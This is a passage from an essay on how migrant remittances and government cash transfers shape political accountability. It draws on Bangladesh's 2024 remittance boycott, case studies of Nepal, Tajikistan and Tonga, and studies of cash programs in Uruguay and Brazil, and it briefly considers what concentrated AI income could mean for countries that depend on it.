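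The boycott targeted foreign currency. When migrants send dollars home through a bank, they add to the reserves the country uses to pay for imports. If they use *hundi*, the South Asian version of hawala, their families still get the money, but the dollars stay abroad.

Das, Prio and colleagues (2026), in *How do the Global South Diasporas Mobilize for Transnational Political Change?*, interviewed ten Bangladeshis abroad about withholding remittances. A man in Germany kept lists of people who needed to send money to Bangladesh and people who needed to bring money out, and paired them at the bank's exchange rate. Other migrants asked travelers to carry cash, or arranged for wealthier acquaintances in Bangladesh to lend to their families. In Saudi Arabia, workers skipped shifts to stand at remittance booths and ask others not to send money.

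Not everyone approved of the boycott. One man thought a long one would hurt ordinary people well before it hurt the government, and others suspected hundi dealers of using the campaign to make a profit. Interviewees also described the risks of taking part in the movement, including threats to cancel activists' passports, and some feared for relatives at home. Nine of the ten lived in North America or Europe and most were highly educated, so the interviews are little help in estimating how many laborers in the Gulf joined.

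Official figures show that remittances to Bangladesh fell sharply in July. The figures for January to June come from Bonik Barta's *Expatriates call for remittance shutdown across the world* (2024), those for July from BBN's *Flow of Inward Remittances Fall by 25% in July* (2024), and those for August from Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh receives $2.22bn remittance in August* (2024).

| Month of 2024 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | June | July | Aug |
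|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remittances to Bangladesh, billions of dollars | 2.11 | 2.16 | 1.99 | 2.04 | 2.25 | 2.54 | 1.91 | 2.22 |

July's total was 25% below June's, but migrants had sent unusually large amounts in June for the festival of Eid al-Adha. The total was only 3% lower than in July 2023. Economists cited in Daily Messenger's *Remittances drop to 1.90b dollars in July* (2024) suggested that migrants were holding money back in protest, while The Daily Star's *Remittance hit 10-month low in July* (2024) attributed the drop to the internet blackout.

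The government had shut down the internet on July 18, and all banks closed from July 19 to 23, as Prothom Alo's *Remittance nosedives to 10-month low in July* reports. Daily figures from UNB (2024), a Bangladeshi news agency, help to separate this from the boycott. Remittances averaged $79 million a day until July 18, then came to just $78 million over the next six days combined. Had the earlier pace continued all month, July's total would have been about $540 million higher. The six days account for this much of the gap:

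6 × $79 million − $78 million = $396 million

Almost three quarters of the shortfall therefore came when banks could hardly process transfers, whether or not migrants wanted to send money. The boycott could account for roughly the other $140 million, in the last week of July, although some of that was probably due to banks that had reopened but were not yet working normally. The boycott may also have already begun during those six days, when the shutdown would have hidden its effect. Even so, the government's shutdown probably stopped more official transfers than the boycott did.

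The interruption was also brief. Remittances reached $120 million on July 31, the highest figure for a single day, perhaps including delayed transfers. They totaled $4.13 billion in July and August, only about $90 million less than in two average months from the first five months of the year.

Hasina fled to India on August 5, about two weeks after the boycott campaign took off. Bangladesh still had $20.4 billion in reserves at the end of July, down from $21.7 billion a month earlier, according to UN Bangladesh's *Bangladesh Market Monitor* (2024). Even the entire drop in remittances since June would explain less than half of that decline. By the day she fled, students had paralyzed transport in the capital, killings by the security forces had turned much of the country against the government, and huge crowds were marching on the prime minister's residence. Das and colleagues write that migrants'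 contributions, including the boycott, had a significant impact, but ten interviews cannot establish this. The timing and the amounts suggest that the uprising would have succeeded without the boycott.

Migrants may still have helped in other ways. They sent documentation of the violence to international organizations and passed on news during the blackout. The boycott also let people who could not march show which side they were on. But it could put only limited economic pressure on the government. The economist Ahsan Mansur called it "an emotional thing" in The Business Post and expected it to fail because migrants had to keep sending money.

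### Sending more at election time

Migrants seem to send money for political ends more often than they withhold it. In *Political Investment*, O'Mahony (2012) estimated that remittances to 81 developing countries rose by 6.6% in election years between 1990 and 2005. The rise was larger in poorer countries and where the election was more contested.

This supports Wright's remark that migrants send more money around elections, but the average effect is uncertain. It was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when O'Mahony compared each country with its own past and accounted for changes common to all countries. The differences between contested and uncontested elections, and between poorer and richer countries, remained significant.

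The best evidence that the motive is political is the difference between contested and uncontested elections, since a donor has more reason to help when the result is in doubt. But a close election can also frighten families and disrupt business, so a migrant may send more just to protect his parents. National totals don't show whether the money was spent on campaigns or groceries. If even part of it is political, the relatives who send it have some influence over recipients, even as it makes recipients more independent of their rulers.

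### What a host government can do

Migrants in the United States sent home record amounts while the government was making it harder to do so. A 1% federal tax on certain remittances took effect on January 1, 2026. The first version of the bill would have charged 5%, and only to noncitizens, including permanent residents, according to the Center for Global Development. Congress lowered the rate after objections at home and abroad, and the final tax applies to all senders, as deBoer explains in *New Federal Remittance Tax Has Taken Effect*. It mainly covers transfers paid for in cash and exempts most of those paid for from a bank account or with a card. The sender owes the tax and the transfer firm collects it, The Tico Times (2026) reports.

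The federal tax on a typical $350 transfer is $3.50. A sender can avoid it by switching to a digital service, which at average prices would also save about $10 in fees. The tax is therefore a weak way to stop the money, though it falls on people who have no bank account or are afraid to use one. Some states charge more. A Tennessee law charges $10 on transfers under $500, and a further 2% on larger ones, according to Pizzolato (2026), in *Tennessee remittance tax adds to Trump's immigration crackdown*. The Tennessee charge on a $350 transfer is nearly three times the federal tax.

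Nobody has yet measured a clear effect of the federal tax. Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean were 5.7% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Remittances to Latin America and the Caribbean Ease After 2025 Surge* (2026) found no sign of a significant impact. Mexico received a record $30.76 billion in the first half of the year, according to LatinNews' *Remittances to Mexico rise in first half of 2026* (2026). The Rio Times' *Mexico Remittances Stay Over US$5 Billion* (2026) reports that Mexico's remittances in September were 1.6% higher than a year earlier.

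Remittances might have risen faster without the tax, so rising totals don't prove that it had no effect. Latin American currencies had strengthened against the dollar, so migrants had to send more dollars to cover the same bills. The tax depends on how the sender pays, and a firm can take cash at a counter in Chicago and forward it electronically, so the fact that 99.2% of remittances to Mexico arrived electronically doesn't show how many were taxed.

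A host government has much more power over the migrants themselves. The Inter-American Dialogue (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in January that most or all of the people the United States was deporting had lived there for more than four years and had been sending money home. The Mexican migrant workforce in the United States was 730,000 smaller in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier. Remittances to Mexico had already fallen 3.9% in 2025.

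In other countries, the threat of a cutoff at first raised remittances. Those to Honduras rose by 27% in 2025. The Inter-American Development Bank thinks much of the region's increase came from migrants who, worried about US policy, worked longer hours or sent their savings home while they could. Savings run out, and remittance growth has since slowed. Manuel Orozco of the Inter-American Dialogue told Global Finance (2026) that fear, not the tax, had slowed growth in the Dominican Republic. A country can therefore look more prosperous while its income is becoming less secure.

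Families in Honduras receive remittances worth almost a third of the country's GDP, but they have no vote on US immigration policy, and their own government can only lobby. Relief may also depend on US voters. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Periódico Zócalo's *Prevén revés a impuesto de 1% en las remesas a México* (2026) reported that they might repeal the 1% US tax on remittances.

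### How many people could stop AI income

The number of independent decisions behind an income affects how safe it is. Suppose each source has a 5% chance of failing in any year. A country with a million independent sources will lose about 5% of its income every year and can plan for it. A country with one source has the same average loss, but each year it has a 5% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing.

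Migrants are like a million separate sources of income only while they make their own decisions. When most of them live in one country, its government or a recession there can affect them all, as Russia can affect Tajikistan's migrants. A government faces less of this risk if its citizens work in several countries. Income from AI might come from a few firms or one foreign state, in which case it would be concentrated from the start. A country could spread the risk by owning shares in many AI companies or running its own AI systems, if it could afford to.

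Kinship also restrains migrants. The Bangladeshi boycott was hard to sustain because it would have hurt participants' own relatives first, and much of the organizing went into finding ways to keep paying them. The same family ties that weakened the boycott make remittances dependable. A firm that stopped paying a country would lose some sales or break a contract, but it would have no relatives there to harm, and its directors could agree to stop in one meeting. Families could not get the money through an informal channel like hundi either, because it would come from the firm and not from a relative who still wanted them to have it.

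Host governments also have a reason not to expel migrants, because they would lose builders, nurses and farm workers. A foreign state that supplied AI income would need no labor from the people it paid, so it would lose little by cutting them off. It could ask for military bases, votes at the United Nations or access to minerals in return for continuing the payments.

The Kyrgyz results suggest that a foreign supplier could use such pressure to weaken a leader it disliked without making an open threat or demand. If payments only shrank, and people reacted as Kyrgyz recipients seem to have done, many would blame their own government. An obvious cutoff might instead rally them behind their leaders.

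## Why Nepal, Tajikistan and Tonga took different paths

Nepal, Tajikistan and Tonga all depend heavily on remittances, but their politics have little in common. Young Nepalis brought down an elected government in two days in September 2025. Tajikistan has had the same ruler since 1992. Tonga's king gave up most of his power in 2010, four years after a riot destroyed much of the capital. These differences suggest that the source of household income is not the main influence on how rulers and citizens behave.

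### Nepal: emigration as a government policy

Until the mid-1990s, few Nepalis worked abroad except in India, whose border they can cross without papers. A Maoist insurgency began in 1996 and grew into a ten-year civil war. In 1999 the government announced it would send 200 workers abroad from every electoral constituency and lend money to people from conflict areas who wanted to go. According to Conciliation Resources' *Mass exodus*, an unstated aim was to deprive the Maoists of recruits.

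The scheme hardly worked. The constituency plan never got going, and only 721 people received loans, and they repaid less than 5% of the money. People left anyway, and by 2001–02 more than 100,000 a year were going to countries other than India. One household in ten had a member abroad in 2001 and one in four a decade later, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Redefining Nepal*.

*Labour Migration and the Remittance Economy* (Sijapati, Lama and colleagues, 2024) uses 179 interviews and a 2016 survey of 401 households to examine how migration and remittances changed power in the villages. Poor families had depended on landlords for land, loans and work. Migration gave them another livelihood, remittances brought competition among lenders, and a shortage of workers let those who stayed ask for more, much as in Sweden a century earlier. People at the bottom of the caste system felt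 politically freer.

However, Nepali Times' *Socio-political impact of migration*, a summary of the research, reports that the new autonomy had no significant effect on voting patterns. The landed elite still had influence over local officials, so poor families kept going to them for favors and protection. Remittances seem to have weakened patronage based on land and credit, but not patronage based on access to the state. Dependence on credit also persisted, since migrants' families relied on moneylenders more than other families did, often to pay for the journey. The researchers do not attribute the changes in village life to migration alone, because the war and the political movements of those years also played a part.

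### Party patronage and missing jobs

Nepal abolished its monarchy in 2008. According to Mulmi's *From Streets to Discord* (2025), three parties took turns in government from 2015 and put loyalists into almost every state body, as well as student and professional organizations. BTI Blog's *Nepal's Gen Z Uprising and the Fight to Rebuild a Broken Democracy* (2025) describes the parties as entrenched patronage networks and the new federal system as a scramble for resources among provincial elites.

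Officials also found ways to profit from emigration. Remittances go straight to families, but workers have to get past officials before they can go abroad to earn them. In one scandal that Mulmi describes, immigration officers at the airport let people leave on tourist visas to work illegally, for a reported bribe of Rs 50,000 for the Middle East or Rs 300,000 for Europe.

Nepal's public services did not collapse as remittances grew, contrary to the simplest version of the neglect argument. National health surveys found that deaths before the age of five fell from 118 per thousand births in 1996 to 33 in 2022. Foreign donors and families' own spending explain some of this decline, so it doesn't prove that the state was generous, but it is hard to reconcile with a government that had stopped caring whether its people lived.

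Mulmi puts unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 in Nepal at 22.7% in 2022–23. *Understanding the Structural Roots of Nepal’s Gen Z Movement*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, gives a rate of 20.8% for 2024 and reports that youth unemployment has been about twice the overall rate for three decades.

Experienced workers also struggle to find jobs. Nil Bahadur Khadka came home after 18 years in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with certificates proving his skills. He spent nearly seven months asking construction companies for work, but none hired him. His old employer then phoned to offer him a better-paid job in Kuwait, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s labour market caught between jobless workers and worker shortages* (2026). A government under pressure to employ men like Khadka might have acted differently, but once he left again, he no longer needed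 a job in Nepal.

### The September 2025 uprising

On September 4, 2025, Nepal's government, led by K.P. Sharma Oli, banned 26 social media networks that had not registered with it. For weeks young people had used those networks to mock the luxurious lives of politicians' children. They called a protest in Kathmandu for September 8. When some of the crowd stormed parliament, security forces fired live ammunition, and by nightfall 19 protesters were dead.

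The next day Oli resigned, and mobs burned parliament, the Supreme Court, party offices, and tax and customs offices around the country. Mulmi puts the total death toll at 74. The army took charge of security. In a vote of 7,586 people on the chat platform Discord, young Nepalis chose the former chief justice Sushila Karki to lead an interim government. The president appointed her on September 12, although the constitution did not allow it.

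More than three quarters of Nepali households relied on remittances, and the amounts were growing, but this had not won the old parties any goodwill. Emigration had not removed enough discontented people to keep the peace either, though some 1,700 Nepalis were leaving every day. Having to leave to earn a living can itself be a grievance, and the geographer Dinesh Paudel counts mass migration among the causes of the uprising, along with insecure work and digital mobilization (Gultasli, in *The Youth Uprising in Nepal Is the Result of Long-Brewing Frustrations*).

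Remittances may have helped people protest by paying for phones, schooling and time, but this is harder to establish. The leaders were mostly young people in cities, where more families have internet access. The Harvard school reports that about 79% of households in the Kathmandu Valley have it, compared with 17% in rural areas. Without a survey of the protesters' household incomes, we can't tell whether people who received remittances were more likely to march than their neighbors, as they were in African opposition districts.

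Bangladesh and Sri Lanka suggest that remittances were not essential to the fall of Nepal's government. Protesters overthrew the governments of Sri Lanka in 2022 and Bangladesh in 2024, though remittances in both countries are well under a tenth of GDP. Staniland (2025), in *Why South Asia's Regimes Keep Falling*, compares both cases with Nepal and argues that patronage and personal rule had hollowed out the ruling parties, so they could not cope when a bad economy angered people and loosely organized movements took to the streets. This explanation fits all three countries, while one based on remittances fits only Nepal.

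### Migrants who could not vote

Nepal elected a new parliament on March 5, 2026, but Nepalis working abroad, 2.5 million by the government's count, could not vote from overseas. The Supreme Court had told the government in 2018 to take measures to let them do so, but no system was ready, as The Globe Post's *Nepali Migrant Workers Influence Polls, but Can’t Vote* (2026) explains.

Many of them campaigned by phone instead. Prajwal Poudel, a data analyst in Saudi Arabia, told his cousin's parents to accept the meat, alcohol and money the old parties offered and cheer for those parties, but vote for the bell, the symbol of the new Rastriya Swatantra Party (RSP). The call went viral on TikTok. Nepali Times' *Overseas Nepali vote bank*, which collected such accounts, adds that a threat to stop sending money is enough to convince a family. Such a threat is hard to ignore because, according to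 International IDEA's *Absent Voters of Nepal* (2025), migration is often the only possible source of income for many households.

Poudel's advice comes close to a method for defeating vote buying, but it also shows that a family can replace one kind of dependence with another, since a mother who no longer needs the party's rice may still need her son's approval. Migrants also supported different parties. Jeevan Kumar Dewan, who has lived in Malaysia since 2001, urged young voters to stay with Oli's party. Ambika Paudel, who works in Qatar and supports another old party, doubted that parents would change their votes because of a phone call.

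The RSP, founded in 2022, won 182 of the 275 seats, including 125 of the 165 directly elected ones (Prothom Alo's *Nepal's RSP party of Balendra Shah wins majority*). Its candidate for prime minister, Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old former rapper, took office on March 27. A migrant-rights campaigner told AFP that pressure from Nepalis abroad had won Shah the Kathmandu mayor's office in 2022. That may be true of a city election with several strong candidates, but the RSP's national win was so large that it probably did not depend on such pressure, though the pressure may have added to it.

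It is still unclear whether the new government will be more accountable. By November 2026 police had arrested two former ministers and six former officials in a case involving billions of rupees, according to headlines in Review Nepal's *Remittances Surge 27% to NPR 703.7 Billion in Q1* (2026). The RSP was also considering impeaching Supreme Court justices linked to an alleged fixer. Removing a judge takes two thirds of the lower house, and the party is two seats short. Its majority lets it pursue corrupt officials but could also allow it to control the courts.

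### Record remittances and fewer new jobs in the Gulf

Shah's government took office four weeks after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. According to a column in The Kathmandu Post, new approvals for Nepalis to work in the Gulf have since fallen by more than half, yet migrants sent home a record Rs 2.363 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in July. In the following three months, remittances were 27.2% higher in rupees than a year earlier, and 16.7% higher in dollars.

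The money can keep rising for a while because it comes mainly from people who are already abroad. About 1.9 million Nepalis are in the Gulf, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Gulf job opportunities are narrowing for Nepalis* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 workers abroad, that a fifth come home each year, and that 200 new ones replace them. If the number of new workers halves to 100, then:

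after one year: 1,000 − 200 + 100 = 900

after two years: 900 − 180 + 100 = 820

The total eventually settles at 500. Halving hiring therefore cuts the number of workers abroad by only 10% in the first year, a drop that higher pay or a weaker rupee can easily hide.

Other destinations and renewed permits have also limited the damage. Nepalis obtained 792,187 labor permits in the last fiscal year, about 6% fewer than the year before, according to Peoples' Review's *Nepali labour migration falls below 800,000 after three years* (2026). The Kathmandu Post's *Europe emerges as major destination for Nepali workers as Gulf uncertainties grow* (2026) reports that more than 53,000 got new approvals for 24 European countries in the first 11 months of that fiscal year. But some people with jobs are no longer earning. Arun Rai, a chef at a hotel in Abu Dhabi, went home on unpaid leave in March and was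 still waiting for a call in September.

If many more come back, the government will face men who want work and who, unlike their friends still in Qatar, can vote.

### Tajikistan: one ruler since the civil war

Tajikistan also had a civil war, and Emomali Rahmon, who came to power during it, has ruled ever since. The war began in 1992, within a year of independence from the Soviet Union, and killed tens of thousands of people. Rahmon, a former state-farm director, became head of state that November. The 1997 peace deal promised the opposition 30% of government posts, but over the next two decades Rahmon removed most of the people who got them.

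In 2015 Tajikistan's authorities banned the Islamic Renaissance Party, President Rahmon's main legal opposition, and jailed its leaders. A referendum the next year exempted Rahmon from term limits. His son chairs the upper house of parliament and would become acting president if Rahmon died or resigned.

Emigration has suited this system. The Tajiks who work in Russia, mostly young men, cannot join a demonstration in Dushanbe, the capital, and their families receive money that the local economy could not provide. Remittances averaged 35.2% of GDP between 2010 and 2018 and have since risen to well over half.

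Remittances to Tajikistan fell by more than half in dollar terms between 2013 and 2016, as falling oil prices and Western sanctions pushed Russia into recession, but no uprising followed. This suggests that the money was not what had kept Tajiks quiet. During those years, Rahmon banned his rivals and freed himself from term limits, possibly because he expected unrest. Tajiks may have blamed him for the lost income, as recipients in neighboring Kyrgyzstan seem to have blamed their president, but they had no safe way to act on it.

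Rahmon's government has also switched off the internet without the consequences Oli faced. In October 2014 an exiled opposition movement, Group 24, used social media to call a protest in Dushanbe. The authorities blocked hundreds of websites, and almost nobody came. A gunman killed the group's founder in Istanbul the following March. Many Tajiks also remember the war and fear another, and Rahmon's supporters use that fear as an argument for keeping him.

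Tajikistan's government has also been able to take private income, including remittances. In early 2010 officials pressed citizens to buy shares in Rogun, a huge unfinished dam. State employees and students reported that they had to pay to keep their jobs or places. The campaign raised more than $180 million before the government suspended it under pressure from the IMF.

Rahmon also differs from the rulers whom Escribà-Folch and colleagues expect remittances to weaken most, because he depends less on a broad party than on relatives in senior posts, the security services and the profits of state companies such as the national aluminum producer. Forces killed dozens of people while putting down protests in the eastern region of Gorno-Badakhshan in 2022, and he stayed in power.

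### What Russia can do to Tajikistan

The Russian government has more influence over Rahmon than his own citizens do. In November 2011 a Tajik court sentenced two pilots, one of them Russian, to eight and a half years in prison for smuggling and other offenses. Russian police rounded up Tajik migrants, and the authorities prepared to deport about 300 of them. Within two weeks of the first news reports of the deportations, a higher Tajik court had freed the pilots.

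Pressure on migrants has grown since March 2024, when gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow and Russian police arrested four Tajik men. Officials stepped up raids and deportations and turned back many Tajiks at airports. Since February 2025, Russia has put migrants without valid papers on a register that restricts their right to travel, marry or use a bank account, and police can expel them without a court order.

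Remittances rose anyway, because the war in Ukraine had left Russian employers short of workers, wages were high, and in 2025 a stronger ruble made each transfer worth more in dollars. Rahmon therefore depends on a Russian government that can send Tajik migrants home without jobs but also needs their labor. That government has shown no interest in making him answer to voters and has even helped him against his critics. For example, a leader of the Gorno-Badakhshan diaspora disappeared in Russia in January 2022 and turned up weeks later in Tajik custody.

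### Tonga: living on relatives, aid and government jobs

Tonga has about 100,000 people, and more people of Tongan descent live abroad than at home, mostly in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. In 1985 Geoffrey Bertram and Ray Watters called island economies of this kind MIRAB economies, for migration, remittances, aid and bureaucracy. Their examples were smaller places such as Niue and Kiribati, but other researchers soon applied the model to Tonga.

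In a MIRAB economy, an extended family works like a multinational company. It keeps some members on the land and sends others wherever wages are highest, and all of them share what they earn. Foreign aid pays for much of the government, which is the main source of salaried jobs. Remittances and aid together pay for imports that the islands could never afford from their exports. Bertram and Watters thought this arrangement could last as long as migrants could get into richer countries and donors kept paying, and they did not regard it as a failed attempt to industrialize.

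The model explains little about who governs, but the tax bargain suggests that a government that relies on aid and import duties will not be very accountable. For most of the twentieth century, Tonga seemed to fit this pattern. The king appointed the cabinet, and 33 hereditary nobles elected as many members of parliament as everyone else combined.

Commoners also depended on nobles for land. The constitution of 1875 led to a system in which every man could claim a plot, but much of the land lay in nobles' estates, and claimants often had to bring gifts and show loyalty. Money from relatives in Auckland or Salt Lake City gave commoners another way to build a house and educate their children, so they could more easily risk offending a noble. Remittances did not simply dissolve the old order, though, because families also spent them on church donations and on the gifts that custom requires at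 noble and royal funerals.

In the 1980s ʻAkilisi Pōhiva, a teacher who lost his government job after criticizing officials, began to publish details of how politicians spent public money. He criticized the government's sale of passports to foreigners, and in 1991 he and church leaders marched on the palace to demand to know where the money had gone. They protested even though hardly any of it had come from Tongan taxpayers, which is consistent with the experiments in Ghana and Uganda on misused aid.

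### From the strike to the 2010 reform

The first decisive challenge to Tonga's government came from its own employees. In July 2005 a new salary scale gave large raises to senior officials and little to everyone else. About 3,000 public employees, including teachers and nurses, went on strike for six weeks. The government gave in, granting raises of 60% to 80% and agreeing to consider political reform. Money from relatives probably helped the strikers go without pay, though nobody measured how much. The strikers also had leverage unrelated to remittances, because the government could not run its schools and hospitals without them.

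In November 2006, when parliament seemed about to adjourn without voting on reform, a crowd in Tonga's capital, Nukuʻalofa, looted and burned much of the business district. Eight people died. Australia and New Zealand sent soldiers and police to restore order. George Tupou V, who had become king two months before the riot, announced in 2008 that he would give up most of his powers.

Since 2010, the people have elected 17 of the 26 members of Tonga's parliament and the nobles have elected nine, and parliament has chosen the prime minister. The king can still veto laws, dissolve parliament and appoint judges. Pōhiva became prime minister in 2014. King Tupou VI dissolved parliament in 2017, and voters re-elected Pōhiva with a larger majority.

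The nobles still have influence, as the latest election showed. Tongans voted on November 20, 2025, and in December the new parliament chose Lord Fakafanua, a noble and the brother of the crown princess, as prime minister by 16 votes to 10 over the incumbent, ʻAisake Eke. Nobles hold only nine seats, so at least seven of the commoners' representatives must have voted for him. Reserving seats for nobles makes the parliament less democratic, but the commoners' representatives had enough votes to choose someone else.

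Migration now threatens the bureaucracy part of the model. Thousands of Tongans a year pick fruit or pack meat in Australia and New Zealand on temporary visas, earning several times what they could at home. Some of them are teachers, nurses and police officers. While a teacher is away, his school gains nothing from his remittances, and the government has to find a replacement on a Tongan salary.

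### Comparing the three

| | Nepal | Tajikistan | Tonga |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remittances as a share of GDP, 2025 | 32.3% | 57.7% | 39.3% |
| Institutions before remittances became large | Contested elections since 1990 | A new state at war with itself | Courts and a partly elected parliament since 1875 |
| How the government treats opponents | Parties compete; police shot protesters in 2025 | Bans, long sentences, pressure on relatives | Some prosecutions; little deadly force |
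| Where migrants go | Gulf states, Malaysia, India | Russia | New Zealand, Australia, United States |
| Other support for the state | Import taxes | State companies, import taxes | Aid, import taxes |
| Change of ruler | By elections and an uprising | None since 1992 | By elections since 2010 |

The size of the remittances explains little of the difference between the three countries. Tajikistan receives the most and has changed the least, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the money frees people from their rulers. The view that remittances let governments escape accountability fits Tonga just as poorly, because Tonga receives more than Nepal and became more democratic while receiving them.

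Earlier institutions seem to matter more. Tonga's courts and parliament were undemocratic, but Pōhiva could sue officials in the courts and question them from his seat in parliament. Nepalis had voted governments out before and could do so again six months after the uprising. Tajiks had almost no time to build such institutions before the war. Norway's history with oil suggests the same.

The other large difference is repression, including whether soldiers and officials will keep carrying it out. Nepali security forces killed 19 people in a day, and the government fell the next day. Tajik forces killed more people in 2022, and their government remained stable. Remittances can cover a protester's travel in either country, but protesting is more dangerous in Tajikistan.

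The effect of where migrants go is less clear. Tongans settle in democracies whose governments also give Tonga aid and want it to be stable and reasonably free, and Tongans in Auckland can criticize a noble without much fear. Tajiks go to Russia, which sends critics of their government back to Tajikistan. These two cases agree with the evidence from Moldova. But most Nepali migrants live in Gulf monarchies where they have no political rights, and many became more impatient with Nepal's politicians while living there. Poudel said he had taken little interest in politics until he left Nepal.

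The size and makeup of the state also affected who could put pressure on it. Tonga is so small that 3,000 strikers were a large part of its salaried workforce. Nepal's parties had filled the state with their own people, so its employees were less likely to lead a revolt, and students led one instead. In Tajikistan, Rahmon can fall back on income from state companies.

Three countries are too few to show which of these differences was decisive. Tajikistan differs from both of the others in its institutions, its repression and its main host country, so any or all of these could explain its stability. Nor can the cases show what effect remittances had, because nobody can observe Nepal without them. Remittances may have sped up a change that was coming anyway, or delayed it by twenty years. The cases do rule out the claims that heavy dependence on remittances always keeps rulers in office or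 always removes them, since one exception is enough to disprove each.

Kyrgyzstan's migrant workers, like Tajikistan's, go mainly to Russia, and remittances exceeded a quarter of its GDP for most of the 2010s. Yet protesters there overthrew presidents in 2005, 2010 and 2020. Dependence on Russian wages therefore cannot by itself explain why Rahmon has stayed in power. Unlike Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan had no civil war, and its presidents never managed to destroy the opposition.

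## Whether income paid by the state has the same effects

Migrants decide which families receive remittances, but if AI took over most paid work, many households might instead live on payments from their own government. These payments could free people from local employers and party agents, but could also make them dependent on whoever controls the treasury.

### Paying oil revenue to citizens

Nigeria earned about $350 billion from oil over 35 years, in 1995 prices, yet GDP per person was no higher in 2000 than in 1965. In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003) proposed dividing all of the country's oil revenue equally among its citizens, or at least its adults. They estimated that each share would be about 43% of GDP per person. The government would then have to tax people to fund its spending, as governments without oil do. Paying out money and collecting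 some of it back is wasteful, but Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian thought the waste was justified because officials find it harder to misuse taxes than oil revenue.

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian rejected a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays out some of the earnings, because they expected officials to raid it in a country with weak institutions. They wanted the constitution to guarantee the payment, so that anyone who didn't receive it could go to court. Oil companies would publish what they paid the government. The plan still requires officials to hand over the money, and the two economists expected some officials to steal it.

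Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed giving oil revenue directly to citizens. Abdih and colleagues replied that remittances already go to households and still seem to corrupt governments. This is a weak objection, because later studies dispute their evidence and remittances mostly escape income tax, whereas Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian wanted the government to tax its citizens.

Abdih and colleagues' equations help show what the tax would change, though their paper does not make the following calculation. In the earlier example, local income is 100, the tax rate is 30%, and the government's self-interest, β, is 0.1. Suppose the country also earns 30 from oil.

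| | No oil | Oil money goes to the state | Oil money goes to households, untaxed | Oil money goes to households, taxed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the government | 10 | 16.2 | 13 | 13 |
| Public services | 20 | 43.8 | 17 | 26 |
| Household's total consumption | 90 | 113.8 | 117 | 117 |

When the state receives the oil money, it provides more services than households would choose to buy. An additional service, such as another clinic, then does little for them, so the government keeps more of the money. Paying the money to households reduces the amount the government keeps from 16.2 to 13, still above the original 10. Taxing the payment restores some services but doesn't reduce corruption any further.

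Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian would answer that the tax bargain lowers β itself. β would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.077 to bring corruption back to 10, and the equations cannot show whether it would fall that far.

### Gratitude for a new payment in Uruguay

After an economic crisis, a left-wing coalition called the Frente Amplio took power in Uruguay in March 2005. It soon started PANES, a temporary program for the poorest households. The program paid each household about $70 a month, more than half of what the average applicant household had reported earning. Nearly 10% of Uruguayan households received the payments.

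*Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito 2009) studied how a government cash program affected recipients' opinion of the government. Officials gave each applicant household a score that predicted its income from facts such as schooling and housing, and only households below a cutoff got the money. Households just below the cutoff were almost identical to those just above it, so any sharp difference in their politics should come from the payment (a method called regression discontinuity design). Cheating was unlikely, because researchers wrote the scoring formula after interviewers had collected the data and kept it secret until the program ended.

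In a survey of 1,942 households near the cutoff, about 91% of those who got the money preferred the government to its predecessor, compared with 77% of those who didn't. The estimated gain was 11 to 14 percentage points, depending on the method, or 11 to 13 in the published version (Manacorda and colleagues, 2011). A few months after PANES ended, the gain was still 8 to 12 points. By then a new program was paying cash to households on both sides of the cutoff at similar rates, though former PANES households still had a food card that the others had not yet received.

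This is close to the opposite of what happened in Mexico, where the PRI lost votes in places with more migrants. People may have been grateful to the government, or may have learned from the payment that this government cared about the poor and would help them again. The data cannot fully separate these explanations. The survey also measured opinions rather than votes, because no national election took place during the study.

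Uruguay's government won this support without threatening anyone. Officials could not take the money away from a family that criticized them, and the ballot was secret. That makes the payment different from patronage, but it could still weaken accountability if it led people to forgive a government's other failures.

### An established payment in Brazil

Bolsa Família, Brazil's main cash program for poor families, began in 2003 and was familiar to Brazilians by the time of the most recent studies. It requires children to attend school and get vaccinated. The money goes straight into recipients' bank accounts, the national government sets the income limit, and anyone can look up who receives it.

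Each Brazilian municipality has a limited number of places in the program, so some families who qualify have to wait. *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence* (Phillips 2025) used a 2017 survey of 1,881 people in 27 northeastern municipalities to compare recipients with people on the waiting list. When asked about a hypothetical offer to buy their vote, 79% of people on the waiting list said they would refuse, compared with 94% of similar recipients. But recipients were no more or less likely to vote for the incumbent mayor or to support the presidential candidate of the Workers' Party, which had created the program.

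Votes did differ between places. Where the share of residents in the program was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of voting for the mayor were 65% lower among people who didn't receive the money and 63% lower among those who did. If 21% of people would otherwise have voted for the mayor, about 9% would do so at those lower odds. Phillips thinks that opposing a mayor who controls jobs and clinics is risky unless many others do it too, and that when more families have a secure income, everyone can be more confident that others will join them.

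The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because it comes from comparing only 27 municipalities, which may have differed in other ways too. In an experiment in the same survey, people expected recipients to resist patronage more where the program was larger, but the result was not quite statistically significant. *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement* (Frey, 2019) gives stronger support for the basic pattern. It used a regression discontinuity design and found that the program reduced both mayors' advantage over challengers and support for parties that rely on patronage.

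The national government did not gain much either. In 2009 it changed how it estimated local poverty, which gave some municipalities extra places for reasons unrelated to politics. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* found that these municipalities had 13% more recipients as a result. Turnout in the next presidential election rose by about 0.3 percentage points, but the president's party made no reliable gains, and mayors and governors gained nothing.

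Losing state payments may matter more than receiving them. After a 2013 review ended payments to more than 700,000 families, areas where more families lost them had slightly more blank and spoiled ballots in the 2016 local elections. This evidence is weaker than the result for the 2009 change because the government did not choose these families at random.

PANES probably won Uruguay's government more support because it was new and associated with one party. A family has less reason to thank any party for a payment it has received for ten years under a rule that all the main parties accept.

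### Both kinds of money in Mexico

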